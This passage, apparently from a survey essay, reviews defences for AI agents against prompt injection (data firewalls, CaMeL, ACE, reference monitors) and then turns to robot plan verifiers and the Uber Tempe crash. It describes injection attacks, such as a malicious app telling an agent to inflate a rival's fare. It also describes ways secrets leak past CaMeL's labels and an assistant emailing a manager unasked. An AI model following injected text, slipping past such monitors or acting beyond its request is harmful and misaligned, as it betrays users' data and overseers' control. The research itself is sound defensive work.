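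The first input, the set of accepted facts, is hard to supply in practice. In the worked example, the set already includes "the picture for $d_0$ is OK" when the picture checker reports it, so the report counts as reliable partly because the example's designers supplied the answer. A real app can't know in advance which pictures are OK. If it accepts that a picture is OK whenever the checker passes it, comparing the report with the accepted facts adds no protection against the checker's mistakes.

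Alglave and Cousot offer partial help when the designers can't state the domain knowledge exactly. The designers can supply a lower bound $K_{\text{lo}}$, containing only what is certainly justified, and an upper bound $K_{\text{hi}}$, containing everything that might be. A claim is justified in every knowledge base between them exactly when

$$K_{\text{lo}} \vdash c \quad \text{and} \quad K_{\text{hi}} \nvdash \neg c$$

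Suppose the official guidance is unclear about faint shadows on a face. The designers could put the rule "a picture with a faint shadow is not OK" in the upper bound only. A picture without a shadow can still pass. If a picture has a faint shadow, the upper bound implies that it isn't OK, so its status stays unresolved and the guard can withhold permission until a person decides. The designers still have to establish that the bounds are correct.

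Interpretation is the greatest obstacle to using this method with open-ended language. The app's messages have fixed meanings, but Oma might type, "That looks fine now, unless they need the other photo." This could be a confirmation, a conditional confirmation or a question. A language model could choose an interpretation, but its errors would affect every later check. If it has an independent 2% chance of misreading each message and a decision depends on ten messages, about $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ of decisions would depend on at least one misreading. The theorems would still be correct, because they take the interpretation as given.

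The designers can avoid much of this problem by keeping free text out of important decisions. Oma can discuss the form with the agent in ordinary language and then press a button that confirms a particular draft. The button's meaning is fixed, and the guard can check the draft number. This should also work for payments, deletions and other actions with a few well-defined conditions, even if the conversation before them is unrestricted.

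This approach is much less suitable when the agent's product is text. An agent that writes a legal opinion or summarises medical research may make hundreds of claims that no designer listed beforehand, and experts may disagree about which sources support them. A guard could still check that each citation exists or that a quotation matches its source. But designers would need a formal account of the subject to check whether the whole argument is justified, and nobody has one for most open-ended work.

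## Data firewalls and fixed plans in software agents

Every message in the passport app comes from the app's own components or from Oma. Many agents also read emails, web pages and messages from other companies' agents, where a stranger can write anything. Prompt injection occurs when an agent mistakes data, such as a sentence in an email, for an instruction. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem arises because a model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as a single sequence of tokens. He knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that sequence and ignore them in another.

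One response is to train a filter to recognise attacks. Willison considers even a 99% success rate a failure, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of attempts at random, someone who sends 100 different messages has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of getting at least one through. The alternative is to limit what a stranger's text can do, whether or not a filter recognises it as an attack.

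### One booking through two firewalls

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Sahar Abdelnabi, Amr Gomaa and colleagues consider an assistant that deals with another company's agent on a user's behalf. The other agent may try to extract private information or push the user into a bad purchase. Their Data Abstraction Firewall reduces the user's private data to what the task needs before the assistant receives it. A second firewall, the Language Converter Firewall, turns the other agent's messages into a fixed set of fields.

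The paper has a worked example for each firewall, and together they make one booking. Carlos Silva's family lives in Paris and wants to visit Berlin from 15 to 18 March. When the assistant looks up the family's records, the Data Abstraction Firewall rewrites them:

| In the family's records | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Carlos Silva, 45, managing director at TechCorp; his wife, 42; children aged 16 and 12 | Two adults, one teenager and one child |
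| Full street address in Paris | Departing from the Paris area |
| Budget of €8,000, and a list of recent purchases | Budget of €8,000 |
| Carlos's medical check-ups on 10 and 12 June | Not available on 10 and 12 June |
| Passport number and emergency contact | Nothing |

A language model rewrites the records according to a set of rules for travel. It receives the rules and the records, but not the assistant's query or anything from the travel company, so the company can't manipulate it into releasing more. The assistant can't reveal Carlos's employer because it never receives that information. This isolation doesn't protect against the rewriting model's mistakes, and no other program checks its output.

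Each entry on the right follows from the entry on the left, so it is true if the record is true. If the family moved to Lyon last week and nobody updated the record, "Departing from the Paris area" protects their privacy but is false.

The travel company's agent then offers two hotels, the Marriott at €145 a night and the Hampton Inn at €89. It praises the Marriott's spa, asks about the user's usual budget, and asks for his employer's name on the grounds that corporate rates could save 15–20%. The Language Converter processes this message in three steps:

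1. A language model turns the message into a list of fields and values. The message might mislead the model, so this list is only a draft.
2. An ordinary program compares the draft with the fields that the travel rules allow. It keeps a field if its name is on the list and its value has the right form, such as a whole number from 1 to 5 for a star rating. It deletes everything else.
3. The program replaces each hotel's name with a code such as "hotel_1", because a name could contain any text at all. It restores the names in the assistant's replies.

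| Part of the message | Result |
|---|---|
| The Marriott's name | Becomes "hotel_1" |
| Four stars, €145 a night, breakfast included | Kept |
| Question about the budget | Kept as "budget confirmation needed: yes" |
| Request for the employer's name | Deleted, because no such field exists |
| Promised saving of 15–20% | Deleted, because no such field exists |

The spa also disappears, although it is harmless and the family might have wanted to know about it. The converter is the closer of the two barriers to an abstraction firewall in the broad sense, because its model's output is only a proposal until a program checks it.

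Claude Sonnet 4 derived all the rules from example conversations, producing between 112 and 217 fields for each subject area. It compared ordinary conversations with attacks to derive the privacy rules, but used only ordinary conversations to produce the fields, because the attacks would have added fields that only an attacker needs.

### How many attacks the firewalls stopped

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls on ConVerse, a benchmark of 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. In a privacy attack, the other agent tries to obtain information that the task doesn't require. In a security attack, it tries to make the assistant override the user's preferences or take an unauthorised action. GPT-5 compared each outcome with a prepared description of what would count as success. With GPT-5 also playing the assistant, these shares of the travel attacks succeeded:

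| | No firewall | Data Abstraction only | Language Converter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy attacks | 88.5% | 29.3% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| Security attacks | 55.3% | 30.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

The 29.3% must come from details that the privacy rules let through, because the assistant can't disclose data it doesn't have. The converter alone reduced privacy leaks even further, although the assistant then had all the records, because many improper requests never reached the assistant. The converter also provided nearly all the protection against security attacks. The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error.

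Over all three subjects, the two firewalls together reduced GPT-5's privacy failures from 84.7% to 10.2% and its security failures from 60.4% to 3.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the most privacy failures with both firewalls on, at 16.8%. The paper reports little or no loss of usefulness to users, which is true of the quality ratings for most models, but GPT-5's plans covered fewer of the required items in the privacy tests, down from 96.6% to 91.5%.

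As a baseline, Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted AirGapAgent, an earlier design in which a model decides whether each piece of data is relevant, then passes it on whole or blocks it. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against this filter and 5.5% against the two firewalls. The filter did worst on information that was both private and useful for the task, where 76.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 23.8% for the firewalls. If a booking needs only the city, the filter still has to release the full address.

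The comparison is biased in favour of the firewalls, because the baseline has no protection against incoming messages and the test used the two fictional customers whose conversations had supplied the rules. The 29.3% for the Data Abstraction Firewall alone is fairer to compare with 67.3%, since it covers all four travel customers, and it still supports abstraction over all-or-nothing filtering.

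Almost all the remaining privacy failures came from rules that were too loose. For instance, the assistant mentioned "rock climbing and scuba diving" when the benchmark's expected answer was only "high-risk adventure activities". About three-quarters of the remaining security failures involved upselling, mostly in insurance. The other agent offered a real product in the correct fields, without any sales talk, and the assistant accepted it even though the user didn't need it. In the rest, the assistant made the mistake by itself, for example by emailing holiday details to a manager when the user had asked it only to say that he would be away.

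Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude false data from their threat model. A company can invent a price or a star rating, and the program will accept it if it has the right form. They admit that the firewall may even make this fraud harder to notice, because it removes pushy language that the assistant might have treated as a warning sign. They suggest comparing prices with an independent source and flagging implausible values, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night. A false price of €145 would look plausible, so catching it would require the comparison with an independent source.

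### CaMeL

With the firewalls, the assistant can still decide its next step based on what the other agent tells it. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter design, called CaMeL, that fixes the steps before the agent reads anything from outside.

CaMeL builds on a pattern Willison described in 2023, which splits the work between two models. The planner can use tools but reads only the user's request. The reader processes emails and other untrusted text but has no tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it may still change a value the plan uses. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder, the reader has to extract the address from text an attacker may have written. It might return the attacker's address, and the otherwise correct plan would then send the reminder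 there.

To prevent this, CaMeL keeps track of where every value came from. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. They record the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter consults a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function that inspects the call and its inputs and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For Bob's reminder, the program runs as follows:

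| Step | Label on the result | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Get the last email | Comes from an email, so untrusted | Always allowed |
| Have the reader find Bob's address in it | Derived from that email, so also untrusted | None needed, as the reader has no tools |
| Send the reminder to that address | No new value | Allowed if the recipient is on a trusted list; otherwise the user decides |

The plan also requires the reader's answer to be formatted as an email address. This stops the reader from passing on a paragraph of instructions, but the attacker's address also fits the format, so only the policy can block it.

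The design also has a privacy benefit. The planner never receives the contents of emails or files, so a user could run the planner on a company's servers and a smaller reader on her own computer.

Someone has to write and update the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also warn that users asked to approve too many actions will start approving everything. That would remove most of the protection in the last row of the table, where the interpreter depends on the user.

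### Later evaluations of CaMeL

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks in which some of the data contains injected instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on the banking tasks. Banking is hard for such checks because the account number needed to pay a bill may be in a document, and a number from a document is labelled untrusted even when it is correct.

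They also found two ways secrets can get past CaMeL's labels. First, when a program chooses between two branches based on a secret, CaMeL updates the labels only in the branch that runs. But a variable that the program leaves unchanged can also reveal the secret, because an observer can infer which branch didn't run. Second, CaMeL doesn't track the part of its own code that restarts a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the program can run repeatedly, 20 such answers are enough to identify any whole-number bank balance from 0 to 1,048,575.

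Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which these labels cover every operation. They prove a property called noninterference, which means roughly that changing a secret input doesn't change the probabilities of the public outputs. The proof, which they checked with Lean, doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Their banking agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its own policy checks turned off, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. A programmer can still relabel an untrusted value as trusted without changing the value, but only with an explicit command that an auditor can find.

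CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable task performance, and calls this a modest, one-time job. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was significantly slower than simple filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

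*CaMeLoT* objects that CaMeL's policies are "temporally local". A function that inspects one tool call suits a rule such as "pay only approved suppliers", but "pay each invoice only once" also depends on earlier calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's first request completely. A user who pastes a stranger's email into her request therefore gives the planner the kind of text the design is supposed to keep from it.

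### ACE

An attacker may also control one of the agent's tools. CaMeL's planner needs a list of the available tools, and an agent that installs apps from many suppliers gets the apps' descriptions from those suppliers. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious app's description could make the planner of an earlier system, IsolateGPT, leave out a competing app. The paper's own system, Abstract-Concrete-Execute (ACE), plans before it looks at the installed apps.

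Suppose a user wants to compare the fares of two taxi apps, MetroHail and QuickRide, for the same journey, and QuickRide is malicious. ACE handles the request in three phases:

1. The abstract planner, a language model, reads only the request. It invents placeholder apps, such as a fare calculator that takes two addresses and returns a price, and writes a short program that uses them.
2. The concrete planner finds an installed app for each placeholder. A language model judges every pair of placeholder and app separately, so QuickRide's description can't affect the decision about MetroHail. A program then checks where data would flow and rejects the plan if, for example, bank details would reach an email app that lacks clearance for financial data.
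3. The executor runs the plan with each app in its own container, an isolated environment with only the permissions and data it needs. An app's output has to have the type that the plan specifies, and no language model reads it to decide what to do next.

In the paper's example, QuickRide returned a sentence telling the agent to report a higher fare for MetroHail. IsolateGPT followed the instruction and gave the user the inflated fare. ACE expected a price from QuickRide, so it showed an error for QuickRide and MetroHail's real fare. If QuickRide had returned a false but well-formed price for its own taxis, ACE would have displayed it.

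ACE checks the flow of data before the program runs, including in branches that may never run, so it can catch leaks like the first one Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. But Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the check catches every leak, because even their restricted version of Python behaves in complicated ways.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, and none of them caused the attacker's app to run. In 2,000 trials from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attacker's app ran three times, each time because its description suited the user's task. Li and colleagues reasonably don't count these as successful injections, but the three runs do show that an attacker can get an app into the plan by describing it as useful, since the concrete planner relies only on the description.

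Task completion varied more. In InjecAgent, it means only that the expected app ran, since the apps are simulated and nothing checks their answers. A harder test has the agent answer questions from a small database and checks the result:

| Models | Expected app ran (InjecAgent) | Correct result (database questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o with o3-mini | 85.3% | 66.7% |
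| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.7% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 60.2% | – |

These models are old, and newer ones would probably write better plans. Measuring how much ACE itself reduces task completion would also require scores for the same models without it. With GPT-4.1, a request took 12 to 21 seconds on average.

A fixed plan can contain branches and loops, but the planner has to foresee them. It can handle "if the fare is under £20, book the taxi", but not "do whatever my landlord asks in his email", because the steps are in the email. Abdelnabi and colleagues make this objection to fixed plans in general, since negotiating with another agent means reacting to what it says. Their firewalls let the assistant react, but they also leave it open to well-formed offers that the user doesn't need.

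### Is enforcement outside the model necessary?

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that something like these designs is the only way to secure an agent. They start from the idea of a reference monitor, which goes back to a 1972 report by James Anderson. A reference monitor is a component outside an untrusted program that every security-relevant operation has to pass through. In their design, the language model proposes an action $a$ from a finite list, and an ordinary program decides whether to carry it out:

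$$\sigma(a, \text{parameters}, \text{context}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

The function $\sigma$ is deterministic (the same input always gives the same answer) and contains no language model. For example, an AI research assistant might be able to retrieve and summarise documents and send emails, under a policy that forbids emailing confidential material without a separate release step. If hidden text in a document leads the model to propose emailing a confidential file, the monitor denies the request and records it.

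Bhattarai and Vu first claim that training alone can't guarantee that a model will treat untrusted text only as data. Their proof is a sketch, in which they mostly assert that an attacker can imitate any wording the model has learned to trust. The two-worlds argument supports the claim more firmly. Suppose the model receives a request and a web page as one block of text that ends, "Also send the report to Dana." In one world the user typed that sentence, and in the other it was the last line of the page. The model receives the same text either way, so it can't reliably get both cases right.

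This argument doesn't apply if the text differs. A program could put special markers around the web page and delete any copies of those markers from the page. The model would then receive reliable information about who wrote the sentence, a case that Bhattarai and Vu's theorem excludes by assumption. But the model might not act on that information. Li and colleagues tested StruQ, a method that marks instructions and data separately and trains the model to respect the difference. With a small Mistral model, 7% of the InjecAgent attacks still succeeded.

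Bhattarai and Vu's second claim, that enforcement outside the model is necessary, follows almost directly if security means a guarantee, because a learned defence always leaves some chance of failure. The theorem doesn't estimate that chance, though, so it applies equally to a model that fails once in a trillion attempts and one that fails every other time. Whether a guarantee is necessary depends on what the agent can do. Bhattarai and Vu are most concerned about agents that read untrusted text, have access to private data and can act on the outside world. They argue that a 5% success rate for attackers is not reassuring if one success can leak a password. That is convincing for an agent with access to passwords, but much less so for one that can only recommend films.

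Enforcement outside the model also doesn't have to be deterministic. For example, a person who approves each payment may judge the same request differently on different days. Attackers can't tire out or persuade a program, but programs can have bugs, as the leaks in CaMeL illustrate.

### Is it sufficient?

The third claim is that the design is sufficient for authorisation, which means preventing actions that the policy forbids. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem is that if $\sigma$ is correctly implemented and every action passes through it, no output from the model can cause an action that $\sigma$ denies. This is true, but as with the theorem about self-licensing, much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. The theorem is useful in practice because it lets engineers inspect a small program instead of trying to predict the model's behaviour, which is hard.

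The assumptions take work to satisfy. The monitor has to detect that an email contains confidential material, which is easy if the model attaches a file and difficult if it paraphrases one. The safe solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading a confidential file as confidential, but this blocks many harmless emails. Bhattarai and Vu call this problem over-tainting and propose explicit release steps to relieve it. They also propose tests for the balance between security and task success, including no forbidden actions and a loss of less than 10% in task success, but report no results. CaMeL would fail the 10% test on the banking tasks, where Garby and colleagues found that utility was halved.

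Bhattarai and Vu carefully separate authorisation from safety in general, giving the example of a user who has permission to send emails and sends a harmful one. Their claims about knowledge are less careful. They call their design the minimal one that preserves "epistemic integrity", by which they mean that people can identify a claim's sources, reconstruct the reasoning behind it and rule out unauthorised influences. They don't prove that no simpler design would do. A log of the agent's actions also can't establish how the model got from its sources to its conclusion, because it doesn't record the reasoning inside the model. Even a claim that met all three conditions could be false, because an identified and authorised source can be wrong.

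### A permitted payment to a false account number

Suppose a shop's agent has to pay £1,200 to a supplier, Hartley Plumbing. The account number is in the shop's supplier register, which only employees can edit. In June, a fraudster phoned the shop, claimed to be Hartley's new bookkeeper, and persuaded a clerk to enter a different number. The agent now proposes the payment, and the barriers check it:

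| Check | If the account is Hartley's | If the account is the fraudster's |
|---|---|---|
| The plan comes only from the user's request | Pass | Pass |
| The number has the right form | Pass | Pass |
| The number's label shows a trusted source, the supplier register | Pass | Pass |
| The policy allows payments of up to £5,000 to registered suppliers | Pass | Pass |
| Who receives the £1,200 | Hartley | The fraudster |

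The label is correct, because the number did come from the register. The policy permits the payment, so this isn't an authorisation failure either. The barriers receive the same information in both columns, so they have to make the same decision. A guard against outdated evidence would read the register again just before paying and get the same number.

If Hartley emails the shop its correct account number, CaMeL still labels the number untrusted, and the policy blocks the payment or asks the user to approve it. Like the agent, the user usually can't tell whose account the eight digits belong to.

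Labels are still useful because some sources are more reliable than others. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 payments to account numbers from the register, one of which is false, and 100 to numbers from emails, five of which are false. About 99.5% of all the numbers are right, but the label separates the register's numbers, which are right 99.9% of the time, from the emailed ones, which are right 95% of the time. A policy that holds every payment to an emailed number stops five bad payments and delays 95 good ones. It still lets through the payment to the false number in the register, because the label can't distinguish that number from the other 999.

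To catch that number, the shop needs an observation that depends on who owns the account. Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account before sending money. The shop's policy could require a match for every payment to a changed account number, and the program could enforce this whatever the model proposed. If the fraudster had opened the account in the name of Hartley Plumbing, the names would match, and someone would have to call Hartley at the phone number on an old invoice.

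## Robots and vehicles: checking a predicted scene against the observed one

The shop can hold a payment while someone phones Hartley Plumbing. A robot arm or a car has much less time to check, because the scene keeps changing. But its cameras and other sensors supply new observations many times a second, which software can compare with the predicted scene.

### Predicting actions and images together

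Many robots choose their movements from a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the block in the bowl". A world action model also predicts the images that the camera should record during those movements:

$$(\hat{A}_{t+1:t+H},\ \hat{O}_{t+1:t+H}) = \pi(o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current camera image and $\ell$ is the instruction. The model $\pi$ returns the next $H$ actions, $\hat{A}$, and compressed versions of the images that should accompany them, $\hat{O}$.

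The robot usually carries out a fixed number of actions before running the model again. If it runs the model after every 16 actions, it can correct mistakes early but spends much of its time waiting. With 64 actions it works faster, but most of its movements depend on an old image. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary the number according to how well the prediction matches the observed scene.

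The added verifier is a small neural network that runs while the robot moves. It receives the latest camera image, the predicted images from around that moment, the next planned actions and the instruction. It returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that those actions will still work. If the confidence is below 0.5, the robot discards the remaining actions and runs the large model again. Otherwise, it continues. Because the predictions are already in memory, a check takes 0.015 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for an earlier method that runs the large model at every check.

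Measuring how much the two images differ would be simpler but less useful, because a passing shadow changes much of the image without affecting the task, while a slight turn of a block barely changes the image but may keep the block from fitting between the gripper's fingers. In simulation, a verifier that only compared images had a success rate of 85.1%, compared with 88.2% for the full verifier.

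### A grasp that slips

In one trial with a real robot and a block, the robot completed 64 actions, began another 64, and stopped after 16 of them because the confidence had fallen. A new prediction finished the task in 19 actions. Without the verifier, the robot kept to its old plan and failed. Wang and colleagues don't give the physical cause, but suppose the block slipped out of the gripper. The second sequence might then have gone like this, with invented confidence values:

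| Actions completed | Predicted image | Camera image | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gripper around the block | Gripper around the block | 0.9 | Continue |
| 8 | Block just above the table | Block just above the table, slightly tilted | 0.7 | Continue |
| 16 | Block high above the table | Block on the table, gripper empty | 0.2 | Replan |

The other 48 actions would have moved the empty gripper to the destination and opened it. The new prediction starts from the latest camera image, so the robot can go back for the block.

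The command to close the gripper was the same whether or not the block slipped. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) points out that such a command is not sufficient evidence that the robot is holding anything. The camera image can supply that evidence because it differs between the two cases, much as a read-after-write check can reveal that a folder is missing. If the gripper hid the block from the camera, the two cases could look the same, and the robot would need another view or a force sensor.

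### How much the verifier helped

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each, and on six real tasks with a two-armed robot, including stacking bowls and clearing a table. The simulated results below come from scenes with random variations:

| | Replan every 16 actions | Replan every 64 actions | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: success | 85.7% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
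| Simulation: average time | 24.5 s | 13.7 s | 16.2 s |
| Real robot: success | 65.8% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Real robot: average time | 84.4 s | 38.8 s | 41.1 s |

The verifier saves a lot of time over replanning every 16 actions, about half on the real robot. Its gain in success rate is less certain. In simulation it beat the fixed 64-action plan by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. On the real robot, every task's success rate is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 attempts per task. If so, the 13-point gain over the 64-action plan is probably real, but the 9-point gain over the 16-action plan could be chance.

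To find out which inputs matter, Wang and colleagues removed the verifier's inputs one at a time on the five hardest simulated tasks. The success rate was 76.4% with the full verifier and 72.4% without the camera image, slightly below the 74.0% of a fixed 64-action plan with no verifier. These gaps are small for 500 attempts, but one would expect them, because without the image the verifier can only compare the large model's predictions with each other.

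The verifier also makes mistakes. In about 2,000 matched episodes, when its output was "replan", the same task without a verifier failed 77.8% of the time. When its output was "continue", the task still failed 31.6% of the time. Its training may explain some of these misses. Many of its examples of failure were successful demonstrations that the researchers had altered so that the actions were wrong for the scene, for example by reversing the gripper's movement. Only a small number of real failed attempts could teach it about slips, in which the robot follows the planned actions but the scene has changed.

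### Choosing a plan before anything moves

A robot can also check a plan before it starts. Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model that accepts images, GPT-4o, receives a camera image and a goal, such as "put the red block to the left of the blue block". It proposes three plans made up of pick-and-place steps.
2. A world model predicts the scene after each step of each plan.
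3. A learned critic scores the predicted scenes. One part checks whether each scene follows plausibly from the one before. The other estimates the probability that the last scene meets the goal.
4. The robot carries out the plan with the highest combined score if that score is at least 0.5. Otherwise the language model proposes new plans, at most twice. If none passes, the robot carries out a plan that the critic hasn't accepted.

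Eze and Crick ran six tasks ten times each on a cheap robot arm with four coloured blocks. Verify2Act succeeded in 50 of the 60 attempts. The same system with an earlier world model succeeded in 37, the language model alone in 32, and a version that predicted full pictures in 28.

Better plans explain at most four of Verify2Act's 18 additional successes, because the language model alone already chose a correct plan in 56 of 60 attempts. The other successes, at least 14, must come from fewer slips in carrying out the plans, although every method used the same movement skills. The reduction may be due to chance, or the plans that the critic preferred may have needed easier movements.

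All ten of Verify2Act's failures were slips in grasping or placing a block, which the critic could not have detected in advance. Eze and Crick trained the world model in a simulated copy of the workspace that leaves out the arm and moves each block straight to its target, with some error in the final position, so no block in the training data ever falls from a gripper. The world model therefore predicts that the block arrives, and the critic checks a plausible sequence of scenes that ends at the goal.

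The critic's approval is also less reliable when the prediction is poor. With the earlier world model, plans the critic accepted succeeded 59% of the time, while plans it didn't accept succeeded 67% of the time. Verify2Act's own world model did much better in a separate test on 42 real scenes. The system ranked a correct plan first 97.6% of the time when software first redrew each camera image in the simulator's style. With the original images, it did so 71.4% of the time, still far above the 6% expected from guessing.

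### What a new observation adds

Verify2Act starts from a real camera image but then compares only predictions. Before the arm moves, a grasp that will hold and a grasp that will slip can look identical, so the critic must score both the same. Wang and colleagues' verifier receives another image after the grasp, when the two cases look different.

The difference can be large for plans with several steps. In Eze and Crick's trials, 82.5% of Verify2Act's steps succeeded. If steps succeed independently, a correct three-step plan works only $0.825^3 \approx 56\%$ of the time, however thoroughly the critic has checked it. If the robot instead checked the scene after every step, detected every failure and retried once with the same chance of success, each step would succeed $1 - 0.175^2 \approx 97\%$ of the time, and the plan about 91% of the time.

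Checking in advance is still useful for mistakes that the robot can't undo. A camera can show that the robot has poured water into the wrong bowl, but only afterward. A robot could use both methods, with a critic to reject bad plans and a verifier to detect when a good plan goes wrong.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

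The software classified every object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's earlier positions.

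The last column below gives a rough estimate of the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car in time, calculated as $v^2/2d$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $d$ is its distance from the point of impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 |
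| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Over 40 |

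If two readings a second apart put the woman 1.4 metres further across the road, together they show that she is crossing at walking pace, but the second reading alone shows no movement. Each time the software reclassified her, it had only one position to work from. When a class lasted long enough for a second reading, the software also assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, which was to travel along the lane. The sensors detected her throughout, but the software's representation of where she was going was wrong until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

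At that point the software classified the situation as an emergency, which its designers had defined as one that needed braking above 7 m/s² or a very sudden change in braking. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding back the brakes for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and searched for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no alert that it had started. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

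The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

The delay was only part of what was wrong with the emergency braking. When it began, the car was moving at 19.3 m/s, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the speed at impact to

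$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in these simulations that the sensors worked perfectly.

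### Braking for nothing or braking too late

Uber added the delay because its software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist, and sudden braking is dangerous in traffic. The concern was reasonable, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many followed unnecessary braking. It accepted that a short pause may make technical sense in an experimental system, but objected to combining the pause with a rule that kept the car from braking to reduce the force of a crash.

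Suppose the software detects 1,000 emergencies, of which 10 are real, and that a one-second wait exposes 900 of the 990 false ones. Waiting then prevents 900 unnecessary hard stops. In each real emergency, though, the car travels about 19 metres further before it brakes. If an unnecessary stop does 1 unit of harm and the delay adds $h$ units in a real emergency, waiting is better only when

$$10h < 900$$

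which means that $h$ must be below 90. With a person in the road, it could easily be higher.

The car could also brake gently while it checks. Braking at 3 m/s² would slow it by about 7 mph in a second if the alarm was real, and it could speed up again with little harm done if the alarm was false. Gentle braking is most effective early. When the car first detected the woman, braking at 1.8 m/s² would have been enough to stop it. The car can slow down for an object without knowing whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian, but it would then slow down for many objects that never enter its lane.

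The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what Uber changed after the crash. The new software had no delay, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could brake hard to make a crash less severe, and Volvo's system stayed on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show what would happen at 45 mph. Uber also ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that braking would have begun more than four seconds before impact. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about other crashes because Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

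The designers of a barrier have to consider what will happen in the world while it blocks an action, and the blocked state should be the safer one. Blocking a payment leaves the money in the account, but when Uber's software blocked the brakes, the car kept moving at more than 40 mph. A robot arm is between these cases, because it can usually pause safely, but not if it is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's hand.

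### When a scene model is good enough

Uber's software often had a model that was adequate for deciding whether anything was in the car's lane at that moment, but not whether anything would be there two seconds later. Quartey argues that a robot needs to judge whether its model of a scene is adequate for the decision it has to make. In his example, a robot is asked to move a book from a table to a sofa. Identifying the right book, table and sofa is enough to understand the request. To carry it out, the robot may also need to know whether something blocks its grip and whether the book will rest securely on the sofa.

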